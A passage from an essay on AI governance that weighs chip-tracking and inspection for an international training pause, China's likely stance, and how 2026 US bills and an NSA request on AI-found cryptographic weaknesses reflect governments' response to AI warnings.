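Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem. Much of its computation is running the model on tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. If a treaty let companies keep selling their existing models, they would have a legitimate reason to keep huge data centres running, and inspectors would need fairly intrusive access to confirm that nobody was using those data centres to train a better model.

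The campaign group PauseAI is optimistic about finding the chips. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* argues that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply tightly enough to keep chips from countries that refuse to cooperate. But in December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he had been unaware of any diversion. If the manufacturer doesn't know where its chips are, an inspector can't find them from its sales records.

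Karnofsky's worry about a leap when a pause ends also applies to chips. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, whom PauseAI quotes, calculates that if chip performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, developers could buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money after ten years. PauseAI therefore wants the pause to cover hardware research too, which would give inspectors another industry to monitor.

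### The objection that China would not pause

Scott Bessent's objection in September 2026, that America can't pause because China won't, is a good argument against an American pause with nothing in return. It has less force against a treaty, because neither country would have to stop until the other did. If China refused, the United States would lose some time in negotiations but could keep training models throughout. The serious danger is that China might sign and then cheat, which is a reason to insist on inspections.

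China's government can at least restrain its developers. Since August 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt research that isn't offered to the public, which leaves much the same gap as the European law. But the Chinese state faces few legal obstacles to closing it.

It is less clear whether China's government wants to stop its developers from training dangerous systems. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, then a vice premier, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver can't confidently use the accelerator without reliable brakes, and warned against disorderly competition between countries. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for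 cooperation on AI. These statements make it hard to argue that Chinese leaders don't care about the risks. But China did not offer to stop training in any of them, and Li's proposal was at least as much about giving poorer countries access to AI as about restraint.

Chinese researchers have gone into more detail. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance, and the option of shutting a system down. It also calls for coordinated verification so that countries can check whether developers keep their commitments. The report doesn't represent the position of China or of any contributor, and it treats crime and misinformation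 as more pressing than catastrophe. Still, its recommendations would be a reasonable starting point for negotiations.

Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that most had institutions for governing AI but were weaker on technical testing and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

China's position in the race is a stronger reason to doubt that it would accept a freeze than anything its officials have said. A freeze would leave American companies ahead, perhaps permanently. The United States might have to offer something in exchange, such as access to chips for approved uses. But a government that expects to lose the race has a strong interest in nobody winning it, so China may come to prefer a verified freeze to an American superintelligence.

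### Whether warnings move governments

All these arrangements depend on governments acting on bad news. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares argued that they mostly wouldn't. He saw the COVID-19 pandemic as a rehearsal. Gain-of-function research can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. If governments couldn't agree to ban it after a pandemic had killed millions of people, he saw little hope that they would agree on AI. He thought a ban on the virus research should have been much easier, since few people wanted to do it and much of the funding was public.

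The comparison is a little unfair, because scientists still dispute whether the pandemic had anything to do with a laboratory, whereas OpenAI said within weeks which models were responsible for the Hugging Face incident. The US government also eventually acted on the virus research when, in May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments. But that order came five years after the pandemic began and applied to only one country's funding, so Soares could fairly cite it in support of his argument.

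American politicians reacted much faster in 2026. Trahan wrote that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability motivated her to support a federal AI bill, according to LawAI, a legal research group. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" led to another bill, which would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

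The proposals also became stricter. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, and all three included a power to block models. The White House, which had resisted binding rules, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licences as a formal version of the administration's current approach to releases.

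None of this had become a federal statute by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That same week, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that the companies' new transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Soares was too pessimistic about whether politicians would respond, but so far he has been right that warnings would not quickly produce a binding limit.

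The most direct government request to stop work concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

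The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause by two American companies mainly delays the people who would repair them. Her argument is strongest where defenders can replace the vulnerable system. According to Hashim and colleagues, the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards. New standards would protect users no matter who discovered the weakness, without restraining every AI developer. Her argument is harder to apply to a model that nobody can control, because more research on that model may increase the danger before it produces a defence.

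The NSA's request also went only to the companies that had come forward. It did not limit foreign developers or American ones that had found similar weaknesses and said nothing. If governments usually respond to a warning by asking the company that gave it to stop, other companies will have a reason to keep their findings to themselves.
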